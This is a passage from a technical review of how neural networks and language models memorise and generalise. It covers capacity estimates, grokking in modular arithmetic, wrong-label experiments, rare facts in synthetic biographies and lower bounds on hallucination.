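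This happens because the formula uses one model for the whole text. A code that used the oracle for the words and the trained model for the number would recover all 13 bits. A weak reference model has the opposite effect, since any general knowledge it lacks counts as memorisation. For example, a reference model that could not multiply would make a correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ look memorised.

An extraction test gives evidence that does not depend on the reference model. Morris and colleagues gave their models the openings of training texts and of unseen test texts. Models trained on small datasets could complete their training texts exactly. As the datasets grew, the success rate on training texts fell until it matched the rate on test texts, so the remaining completions were probably due to generalisation. This result applies to the average text in a collection without duplicates, and a few memorised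 texts would hardly affect the rate.

### Double descent and the word "grokking"

On both random strings and web text, double descent began when the information in the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. With random strings, the lowest possible test loss is 11 bits per token, which a model reaches by giving every token the same probability. A model that has memorised its training strings makes confident predictions about new ones and is usually wrong, so its test loss is higher. The later fall in loss can only be a return towards uniform guessing. With text, the loss can fall further because there are patterns to learn.

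Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to generalise. This resembles the toy network's change from data-point features to general ones, but the evidence is loss curves, which show little about how the models represent their data. The match with capacity is also less exact for text, because the information content of a text collection is an estimate.

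Morris and colleagues write that "grokking" begins when capacity is full. Most researchers use the word for a change within one training run, whereas this experiment compares models trained separately on datasets of different sizes. According to *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), a model has to memorise all its training data before it can grok, but the change that Morris and colleagues describe comes when a model can no longer do so.

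Spare capacity alone does not produce grokking, in which a model generalises long after it has memorised its training set. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit. Some models with much more capacity than they needed to memorise the training set generalised without any delay. The model size at which every run showed a delay was related to the size at which memorising random labels became as fast as learning the rule.

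The 2026 ICML version of *How much can language models memorize?* no longer mentions grokking in its abstract. It keeps the 3.6-bit capacity estimate and the finding that unintended memorisation falls once capacity is full, neither of which depends on the term.

### An 8-billion-parameter model

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters has a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, this capacity amounts to about 0.002 bits per training token, or 0.1 bits for a passage of 50 tokens.

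Even a model that predicts text well might need another 3 bits per token to reproduce ordinary text exactly, or 150 bits for the passage. At that rate, the model's whole capacity would hold 9.6 billion tokens, about one in every 1,600 training tokens. It would hold fewer in practice, because general knowledge takes up some of the same space. The model therefore cannot store the average passage and can memorise only a small selection of its training text.

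The largest model in the random-string experiment was about 400 times smaller than this one, so the 3.6-gigabyte figure is an extrapolation. Morris and colleagues tested their account indirectly on larger models. They fitted a formula that takes the ratio of capacity to dataset size and predicts how well someone could use a model's loss on a text to tell whether the text was in its training set. For models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the predictions were generally within 1.5 points of the measured scores.

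The conclusion about the average passage does not depend on the extrapolation. The estimates in the table range from 0.5 to 3.95 bits per parameter, and the highest would give about 0.002 bits per token. A parameter stored as a 16-bit number cannot hold more than 16 bits, and even that unattainable limit would give only 0.009 bits per token.

Other uses of the estimate are more sensitive to its exact value. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) aims to estimate the unpublished sizes of models from the facts they can store, assuming 2 to 4 bits per parameter. That range alone would make such an estimate uncertain by a factor of two.

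An average also doesn't show which passages a model memorises. The 15 trillion tokens include repeats, so a passage that occurs 1,000 times counts 1,000 times towards the total, though the model only has to store it once. In the experiment with Zipf frequencies, models memorised the strings roughly from most to least common.

But the rarer strings, which the models memorised later, needed fewer exposures. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to practice, because models that had memorised many random strings became faster at memorising others. When they replaced all the strings with new ones partway through training, the models learned the new set faster than the first. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single exposure. A model can therefore store a text it has seen once, even when it has far too little capacity to store most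 of its training data.

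## Synthetic tasks governed by one rule

Modular addition has one rule that fixes every answer, unlike the random strings in the capacity experiments. Addition modulo 113 uses the whole numbers from 0 to 112 and wraps round after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. An experimenter trains a network on some of them and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no sign that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

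### Memorising first and generalising later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the late jump in test accuracy that gives the paper its name. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on tables of this kind, mostly with a modulus of 97. In their best-known run, they trained it on half of the table for modular division. The network fitted the training entries in fewer than 1,000 steps, hardly generalised before step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all the other entries right.

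Some rules were too hard for the network to learn. With x³ + xy² + y (mod 97), it memorised the training examples but failed to generalise in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, for 40,000 passes with weight decay. The trained network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock face, and adds the angles. It does this at five frequencies k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and gives each candidate answer c a score close to

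score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the inputs and αₖ is the weight of frequency k. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. With a single frequency, the nearest wrong answer would have a cosine of 0.998 and would be hard to tell from the right one. Few wrong answers come close to 1 at all five frequencies.

This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues then used it to track the rule and the memorised answers separately during training. They measured the error with only the five frequencies left in the output, which shows how well the rule works alone. They also measured the training error with those frequencies removed, which shows how much the network can do by memory.

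For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 or so, the circuit for the rule grew and the network relied less on memorisation, although its training and test errors hardly changed. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank sharply, the memorised solution disappeared and the test error suddenly fell. The network had therefore built most of the circuit well before test accuracy jumped. Test error had stayed high because the memorised solution added wrong scores on new pairs until weight decay removed it.

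Networks don't have to memorise before they generalise. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, training and test error fell together. Song and Ye fitted formulas for how long memorising and generalising take in networks of different sizes, using moduli up to 139. Extrapolated further, the formulas predict that above a modulus of about 168, no network would consistently show a delay between memorising and generalising. This fits the idea that a larger table takes longer to memorise.

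### Why the rule displaces the memorised answers

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch by the cost of each solution in weights. Weight decay adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of squared parameters)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gets every training pair right can still reduce its prediction error by making its answers more confident, but this takes larger parameters. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with smaller parameters. If a network contains both a memorising circuit and a circuit for the rule, it can reduce the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. Grokking also requires the network to learn the efficient circuit more slowly than the other, since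 otherwise there would be no delay.

Memorising each new training pair requires larger weights, much as each new example did in the polygons of the toy network. The rule already gives the right answer for the new pair, so it can use the same weights as before. There should then be a critical dataset size below which memorising needs smaller weights than the rule, and above which it needs larger ones.

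Varma and colleagues tested the premise by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on so many correct pairs that they relied almost entirely on the rule. To give equally confident answers, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the networks that used the rule did not.

The theory also predicted that grokking could be reversed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they had learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset with the same correct labels. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. As predicted, the size at which this happened hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. Near this critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with intermediate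 test accuracy, such as 83%.

However, the critical size depends on the network's starting point as well as the task. Networks that had first learned the rule fell back to about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from scratch reached that level with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept of a critical size oversimplified, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

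### How much depends on weight decay

Several papers from 2026 confirm that weight decay controls the timing. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths, with a modulus of 97:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average steps to grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 20 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
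| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 made grokking about six times faster. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives a delay inversely proportional to the product of weight decay and learning rate. The derivation is exact only for linear models, but the delays Kim measured in modular addition followed the same pattern. By that pattern, the runs with weight decay of 0.01 might have needed more than 100,000 steps, so some may simply have stopped too early.

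Too much weight decay destroys the rule as well. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps 7,560 training runs on addition modulo 23 across many learning rates and weight decay strengths. Some runs memorised the training set, some grokked, some never fitted the training set, and some fitted it but later stopped fitting it.

The evidence is mixed on whether grokking needs weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other regularisation, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes a two-layer network that learned modular addition from 80% of the table without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a simplified model in which regularisation changes the delay, but delayed generalisation can occur without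 it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), by contrast, treats weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the wave-like structure forms in a two-layer network.

Varma and colleagues had already named reliance on weight decay as the biggest limitation of their efficiency account. They suspect that gradient descent has other tendencies that favour the rule and that weight decay adds to them. The account is therefore well supported for networks trained with weight decay, but it does not explain every case of grokking.

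### What memorising a sum is worth

Every pair in Nanda and colleagues' training set is a singleton, but by pass 14,000 the network had seen each of the 3,830 pairs 14,000 times. Before grokking, a network that guesses on unseen pairs would get a given pair right about once in 113 attempts if it had not trained on that pair, and every time if it had. The pair's label memorisation is therefore about 0.99 before grokking, and it falls to nearly zero afterwards.

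The table meets the first of the two conditions under which memorising singletons is necessary. If later questions come from the whole table, each training pair has a frequency of one in 12,769, or about 0.3/n for n = 3,830 training examples. A network that only memorised would answer about 30% of those questions correctly, so the stored pairs are useful until it finds the rule. Published test accuracies leave out this benefit because the test pairs exclude the training pairs. The second condition, that the other examples do not reveal the label, fails once the network has found the rule, and the network could then lose every stored pair and remain just as accurate.

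In the experiments where grokking ran backwards, the networks returned to memorising even though the rule gave far better test accuracy, because memorising a few pairs took smaller weights. A network may therefore memorise examples because doing so keeps its weights small, so memorisation is not evidence that accuracy requires it.

### Wrong labels in separate neurons

Memorised answers can be detected even in a network that has learned the rule, by planting wrong labels in its training data. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on about 4,700 pairs, half of the addition table modulo 97. They replaced 35% of the training labels with random ones. Without weight decay, the network reproduced nearly all the wrong labels and still got nearly 100% of the test pairs right.

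A neuron that takes part in the rule has weights that rise and fall in a regular wave as the input number goes from 0 to 96. Doshi and colleagues split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and measured how far one frequency dominates:

IPR = Σ|uₖ|⁴ / (Σ|uₖ|²)²

where uₖ is the strength of frequency k. This inverse participation ratio is 1 if a single frequency carries everything and 1/97, or about 0.01, if all 97 contribute equally. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios.

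To find out what each group did, Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time. When they deleted the neurons with the lowest ratios first, the network stopped reproducing the wrong labels, while its accuracy on the test pairs and the correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. When they deleted those with the highest ratios first, test accuracy fell, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. The separation was imperfect with little or no weight decay, because the low-ratio neurons also cancelled small errors in the scores that the rule produced. Deleting them therefore affected the test loss even where accuracy did not change.

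Weight decay changed how many of the wrong labels the network kept:

| Weight decay | Accuracy on the training labels | Test accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Memorised |
| 5 | Between 65% and 100% | Near 100% | Partly memorised |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | Replaced by the true answers |
| 20 | Chance, after first reaching about 65% | Chance, after first reaching 100% | Not memorised |

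At 15, almost all the neurons had become wave-like. For a wrongly labelled pair, the network's scores peaked at both the wrong label and the true answer. Both peaks appeared even without weight decay, though the one at the wrong label was then higher. The network was thus still applying the rule to pairs whose wrong labels it had memorised.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output during training, also stopped the network from reproducing wrong labels. This time the low-ratio neurons remained, but the network reduced their output.

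Networks differ in how well they learn the rule from such noisy data. Doshi and colleagues used neurons that square their input, which suits this task, and found that ReLU neurons needed more regularisation. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), test accuracy in ReLU networks fell from above 99.9% without noise to below 1% with 30% wrong labels. Even then, the most wave-like neurons kept the relation between input and output waves that the rule requires. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) cites a similar earlier result, in which networks that had memorised shuffled labels kept information about the true labels in their inner layers.

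### Wrong labels on top of the rule

Transformers trained on ordinary addition store wrong answers differently. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 of the 16 million possible sums of two numbers between 1,000 and 4,999, written digit by digit. They gave 2,000 of the training sums (5%) an answer in which every digit was wrong. For example, 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but the training set might give 7143.

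This network learned the rule first. By step 4,000 of 12,000, it gave the true answer to nearly all of the 2,000 wrongly labelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000, it began to memorise the wrong answers, and by the end it reproduced almost all of them while still solving new sums almost perfectly. This order is the reverse of grokking, possibly because the sums are written in digits. Only 16 combinations of first digits exist, and each occurs in about 2,500 training sums, so regularities are much easier to find than in a table of 113 arbitrary symbols.

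Du and colleagues then read off the first digit that each layer would give if the network stopped there. One layer before the end, this was the true digit for about 50% of the wrongly labelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were roughly 0% and 100%. So the network worked out at least part of the true sum and then overrode it. When given the correct first digit, the network produced the rest of the true answer almost perfectly, although it had memorised a different one.

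Du and colleagues found no separate group of neurons for the wrong answers. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, and it kept this pattern after the network had memorised the wrong answers. But for 3536 + 4028, which the training set gave as 6108 instead of 7564, its activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Many small exceptions like this, in neurons that otherwise behaved as before, together produced the wrong answers. To check this, they replaced the activity of neurons in the later layers with that from a copy of the network saved at step 1,000. The memorised answers largely disappeared, and accuracy on new sums did not fall.

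A second task showed more directly that the memorised answers depend on the general computation. A transformer had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" from separate facts about 60 invented people. It needed to identify the mentor to answer correctly, but it could have memorised a wrong answer to the whole question without doing so. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the network's internal activity, the network became worse at giving both the correct answers and the memorised wrong ones, though the wrong ones were affected less.

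### Where the two findings differ

In both experiments, the network still applies the rule to examples whose wrong labels it has memorised. The experiments differ on where it stores these exceptions.

| | Doshi and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One hidden layer, 500 neurons | Transformer with four layers |
| Task | Addition modulo 97, numbers as symbols | Four-digit addition, numbers as digits |
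| Wrong labels | 35% of about 4,700 | 5% of 40,000 |
| Storage | Mostly in separate neurons | In small changes to shared neurons |
| What removes it | Deleting neurons | Restoring earlier activity |

Depth probably explains much of this. In a network with one hidden layer, no neuron can use the finished sum as an input, so the exceptions have to be stored alongside the rule. A later layer of a transformer can start from a nearly complete answer and adjust it. The amount of noise may also matter, because a network trained on 35% wrong labels has far more to store relative to its size. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor is responsible. Doshi and colleagues found that weight decay made the input weights of small transformers more wave-like, but they did not repeat the deletion test on those transformers.

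### Looking for memorisation by cutting it out

One way to find memorisation is to look for parts of a network whose removal deletes the memorised answers and leaves everything else intact. Doshi and colleagues could identify such parts because they knew that the rule takes the form of waves. Varma and colleagues also relied on the known rule. They could not describe how their networks memorise, so they subtracted the rule's contribution from the output and treated the remainder as memorisation. They warn that this underestimates memorisation, because the rule circuit and the memorising circuit both raise the score of the correct answer on training pairs, and the subtraction can attribute some of the memorising circuit's contribution to the rule.

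Du and colleagues' transformer reproduced nearly all of the 2,000 wrong answers, but a search for separate memorising neurons would have found little in it. Such a search could also mislead in the opposite direction, because the networks with batch normalisation contained memorising neurons but had stopped reproducing the wrong labels. Du and colleagues' replacement test did isolate the memorised answers, but it needed a copy of the network from after it had learned the rule and before it had memorised the exceptions. A model trained on natural data may never reach such a point, since it can memorise some examples while it is still learning the patterns behind others.

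A deletion test is therefore more convincing when it succeeds than when it fails. If removing some neurons eliminates the wrong answers and the network still gets new sums right, those neurons were needed for the memorised answers but not for the rule. If no such neurons are found, the network may still have memorised every exception, and the only way to tell is to compare its answers with the list of planted errors.

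## Synthetic tasks with rare features and rare facts

Unlike natural data, a table of modular sums has a single rule that covers every entry, and no entry is rarer than another. Experimenters can separate the effects of these two differences by adding rare features or rare facts to a task they otherwise fully control. If the long tail itself matters, memorisation should persist and remain useful in such a task.

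### Rare features in new combinations

In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge study a linear model whose inputs mix common and rare features. Each input is a list of d numbers. Feature i is zero with probability 1 − pᵢ and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal chances, where

pᵢ = s × i^(−α) / Z, capped at 1

Here s is roughly the number of features in an example, α sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and Z is the sum of i^(−α) over all features. The correct output is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². The learner has to estimate the weights.

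When there are far fewer examples than features, many sets of weights fit the training data equally well. Gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. This solution gives zero weight to any feature missing from the training set, because a nonzero weight would add to the sum without improving the fit.

Rare features seldom occur in the same example. With 1,000 examples, 10,000 features, s = 5 and α = 2, only 17 features are expected to appear at least ten times. If the other 9,983 are counted as rare, an example contains 0.17 rare features on average. About 840 examples contain no rare feature, 146 contain exactly one, and 14 contain two or more.

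The 840 examples are enough to determine the 17 common weights. In an example with one rare feature, the learner can subtract the common features' contribution from the output and use the remainder to estimate the rare feature's weight. One such example gives the exact weight if there is no noise. With noise, the estimate includes that example's noise, so its squared error is about σ².

These errors add up when several such features occur together. Informally, if a new example contains t rare features that each appeared exactly once in training, its expected squared error is at most σ² × t, even if no two of those features have ever appeared together. A feature that appeared r times contributes about 1/r as much error. The full theorem is weaker because it includes constant factors, a factor of ln d (about 9 for 10,000 features) and a further error from the rest of the input. For noisy data,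 the proof also requires α above 2 instead of above 1, so that hardly any example contains two rare features.

In Henighan and colleagues' toy network, by contrast, a feature needed about ten appearances. Each example combined about ten equally rare features, so the network had no familiar features to subtract, which may explain much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues saw a milder form of the same problem in simulations. The error on rare features was roughly proportional to the noise for most values of α, but it was larger at α = 1, where tail features appear together more often.

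### Digit sums and characters seen once

Zhou and colleagues then trained image networks to add three handwritten digits. The digits in the 32,000 training examples followed a Zipf distribution, with 77,435 zeros and only 955 eights. The number of nines varied between runs. Every test example contained at least one nine, usually in a combination missing from the training set. Three networks processed each digit separately and combined the results by addition, a linear layer or a two-layer network, and all three did well. A fourth network read the three images together, as the colour channels of one picture, and did much worse.

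To test singletons, the team took ten images from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and gave each a value from 0 to 9. Each image occurred in exactly one training example, alongside ordinary digits. No rule connects a character's shape with its value, so a network can only memorise the value. Every test example contained two of the ten images that did not appear together in training.

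| How the network combines the images | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, weight decay 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds three separate outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Reads all three together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, the first three networks were typically wrong by about 0.4 and the fourth by nearly 5, if the loss is the squared error, as in the linear model. The fourth network had also fitted its training data almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.002, so memorising the examples was not enough. It had probably stored an answer for each group of three images rather than a value for each character.

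Weight decay harmed the adding network's memory of the ten characters, and it must also have worsened the network's fit to other examples. Guessing the average value for all ten would add only about 0.003 to a mean squared error over 32,000 examples, but the training loss rose from 0.0004 to 0.0245. The worse fit to other examples may explain part of the drop in test performance. The test also reuses the same ten images, so it doesn't show that a network would recognise a new drawing of one of the characters, which Feldman's coupling requires.

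Even so, the experiment is a clear case of useful memorisation in a clean task. The networks learned a general method for adding, but they still needed the stored values because the method could not supply them. Zhou and colleagues expect memorised features to be harmful when their labels are wrong or when they happen to coincide with something irrelevant.

### Invented biographies

As with the Omniglot values, no rule predicts a person's birthday. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated people with random names, genders, birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. Excluding names, these attributes have about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, or 47.6 bits of information per person. They varied the wording of the biographies each time, using 50 sentence templates for each attribute and a random sentence order. An exposure here is therefore one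 occurrence of a fact, in any wording.

After 1,000 exposures per fact, GPT-2-type models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter at their peak, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store facts about roughly 3.8 million people, counting about 5 bits for each person's name. The 2-bit peak is lower than the 3.6 bits per parameter found for random strings, perhaps partly because models in that experiment usually saw each string far more often.

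When each person had only one fixed biography, models stored slightly less knowledge because they used some capacity on sentence structure. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could recite such fixed texts word for word but could answer almost no questions about them.

The counts of 100 and 1,000 describe how much training it takes to fill a model, not how many exposures a single fact needs. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), which compares number formats for training, reports that models rarely learned facts from invented biographies inserted into natural text after eight or fewer exposures, and began to recall them between about 10 and 100. Facts needed fewer exposures when the data was purely synthetic.

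Other text in the training data can reduce how much a model learns about the facts of interest. When seven-eighths of the tokens were what Allen-Zhu and Li call junk, models that saw each fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored only about three-quarters as much as the models without junk stored after 100. Starting each useful text with a special token, much like a web address that identifies a Wikipedia page, raised the amount stored at 100 exposures from a twentieth to half of what models stored without junk. The token adds no capacity, so the models must have had room for many of the facts they failed to learn.

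### Facts that a model never learns

All the facts in those biographies are equally frequent, and ordinary language models learn facts alongside a huge amount of other text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mixed similar biographies with web text and found sharp thresholds.

When biographies of 320,000 people made up a quarter or less of the training tokens, the accuracy of a 70-million-parameter model on them stayed near zero. It rose steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. With 1.28 million people and a 410-million-parameter model, accuracy was near zero at a 30% share and about 80% at a 40% share. Enlarging the model while keeping the mixture fixed produced the same sudden change.

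Longer training hardly helped. Training the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, 20% of them from the biographies, gave it about 3,000 exposures to each biography, but accuracy was still near zero. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store 140 million bits, while all 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits if they hold about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem, in which a model with limited capacity keeps whatever reduces its average loss most per bit. Suppose that biographies make up a share r of the data and that a fact has frequency p within them. Storing one bit about the fact then reduces the average loss by r × p. Suppose also that the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A/M^γ, where C, A and γ are constants. One more bit of knowledge about web text reduces the average loss by (1 − r) ×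 Aγ/M^(γ+1). A model should store the fact only if the first quantity is larger. For small r, the fact's overall frequency therefore has to exceed a threshold

f ∝ 1/M^(γ+1)

A larger model gains less from each extra bit it stores about web text, so rarer facts become worth storing. The change is sudden when all the biographies are equally frequent, because they all become worth storing at nearly the same model size.

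The team then divided 10,000 people into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law, and made their biographies 1% of the training data. For each model size, they found the most frequent group on which accuracy fell below 80%. The frequency of that group fell in proportion to model size to the power −1.15, compared with a power of −1.28 predicted from the loss on web text. On this measurement, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

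Similarly, larger models in the public Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. This evidence is weaker, since page views only approximate how often a fact occurs in training data, and the slope differed between families. Gu and colleagues also expect jumps to be less visible in mixed natural data, where different kinds of knowledge have different thresholds.

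Their account leads to the odd recommendation to delete some of the facts. A model with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy even when the biographies made up 30% of the data, a share that already did too much harm to its general performance. Keeping only a quarter of the people meant that each appeared more often, and accuracy rose to 23.5% while general performance stayed acceptable. Keeping 56.25% of them raised accuracy to 39.8%, but at 62.5% it was near zero again because each person appeared too rarely.

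The packing argument describes the best possible model of a given capacity, not how training proceeds. As the share of biographies fell, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a model would never learn a fact or would learn it only after an impractical amount of training.

Thresholds also occur when models learn rules. Gu and colleagues found the same sudden changes when they replaced some pages in a mathematical collection with exercises on the slope of a line through two points. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), small language models learned the correct way to compare two entities only above a critical density of examples. Below that density, they kept using shortcuts based on how frequent the entities were or where they appeared. A model can therefore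 fail to learn a clean task with a simple rule when the task is a small part of a larger mixture.

### When a singleton is not worth storing

Feldman's optimal learner memorises every singleton because it has unlimited storage. For a model with limited capacity, a singleton is worth storing only if its expected frequency, τ₁, is above the model's threshold.

A model is less likely to memorise singletons when it trains on more data. The expected frequency of a singleton falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, while the threshold in Gu and colleagues' account depends on the size of the model and the kind of text. If the same model trains on ten times as much of the same kind of text, memorising each singleton helps about a tenth as much, but the threshold is the same. Beyond some amount of data, the model does better not to memorise them, which is the opposite of Feldman's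 advice but consistent with his theorem.

The resulting policy is to memorise only the facts that appear more often than some cutoff. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes large language models this way, with each model having its own cutoff. Real cutoffs are unlikely to be so exact, but facts do compete directly. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when a model learned two kinds of fact together, raising the frequency of one kind reduced memorisation of the other.

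*Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) shows that a rule and its exceptions can compete when BERT, a language model from 2018, learns both. In the training text, most facts about a group followed a common pattern and a few broke it. When each exception occurred once, BERT learned all the regular facts and about 80% of the exceptions. With ten copies of each exception, it learned all the exceptions, but its accuracy on the regular facts fell to about 90%. In a separate test without such patterns, it recalled about 80% of the facts that occurred 100 times and almost none of those that occurred fewer than 15 times.

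Trained networks may also store facts less efficiently than the theory allows. In a conference abstract of *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026), a paper on pruning training data, Talwar reports that models recall fewer facts than their capacity permits whenever the training facts contain more information than the models can hold. The shortfall is worse when the facts' frequencies follow a power law. The proposed remedy is to train on fewer facts with more even frequencies, which is consistent with the gains from deleting biographies.

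### Errors about facts missing from the training data

A model that memorised every singleton would still be asked about people whose birthdays it had never seen. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the share of training facts that occur once sets a minimum rate for the resulting errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know".

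Singletons enter the bound because they indicate how much the training set is missing. A fact of frequency q appears exactly once among N examples with probability Nq(1 − q)^(N−1). It is absent from those N examples and then appears as the next one with probability q(1 − q)^N, which is almost exactly 1/N of the first probability when q is small. Summing over all facts shows that the chance of the next question concerning an unseen fact is about equal to the singleton rate, which is the number of singletons divided by N.

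If 20% of the birthdays in a training set occur exactly once, about 20% of later birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays are not in the set. A guess is right one time in 365, so a model that answers all these questions will get nearly 20% of all birthday questions wrong. These errors fall on the unseen people, and the model may still have memorised every birthday that occurs once.

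The exact statement, which holds with probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. The correction terms can be large. With δ = 0, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 7.7% for a million training examples and about 18% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient calibrated algorithm whose error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at most about 13/√N, so the bound is nearly tight for large N.

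In Feldman's Zipf example, about 17% of the training examples are singletons, meaning points that appear only once, so about 17% of new examples are points that did not appear in training. A model can only guess the class of these points. A guess among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, so the lowest achievable error is about 15%.

The bound assumes that the correct answers are random and independent, that the training text contains no errors, and that each fact has only one wording. Errors or varied wording would probably lead to more wrong answers. The independence assumption matters more, because a model that can work out an unseen answer from other facts does not have to guess. Kalai and Vempala exclude systematic facts such as arithmetic for this reason.

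The other important assumption is calibration. Here δ is the difference between how often the model and the training text give responses to which the model assigns a probability above 1/E. Ordinary training tends to make δ small, since otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling all those probabilities up or down together. Later training can make calibration worse. For example, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

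The main objection to treating such errors as inevitable is that a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues accept this and describe a program that has a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". The program never gives a false answer, but it is not calibrated. They therefore limit the bound to models that have completed only the first stage of training. They blame the errors that remain in finished products largely on benchmarks that give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

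Experiments with a small artificial model are consistent with both parts of this argument. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), false statements increased roughly in line with the share of facts that occurred once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its rate of false statements.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model cannot avoid errors just by being poorly calibrated. They study the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. If true statements are very rare among possible statements, and nothing in the data distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, a model that innovates will almost certainly produce some falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration helps only to the extent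 that the model stops making new statements.

Limited capacity can cause errors even about facts that occur many times. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make errors about such facts, but they did not consider how much a model can store. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats a model as a compressed list of facts used to recognise true statements. When memory is scarce, the best strategy under the paper's measure of loss is to be confident about every fact on the list and equally confident about some false statements. More capacity would reduce these errors, but the model still could not learn a birthday that the training text never mentions.

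## Texts that occur once in a web corpus

Researchers who generate artificial biographies know how often each fact appears in their data. With web text, researchers have to search for copies of a passage, and the count depends on what they accept as a copy. A theory about examples seen once is therefore hard to test on a language model trained on web text, because a passage that a search finds only once may have many similar passages in the same corpus.

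### Counting exact copies

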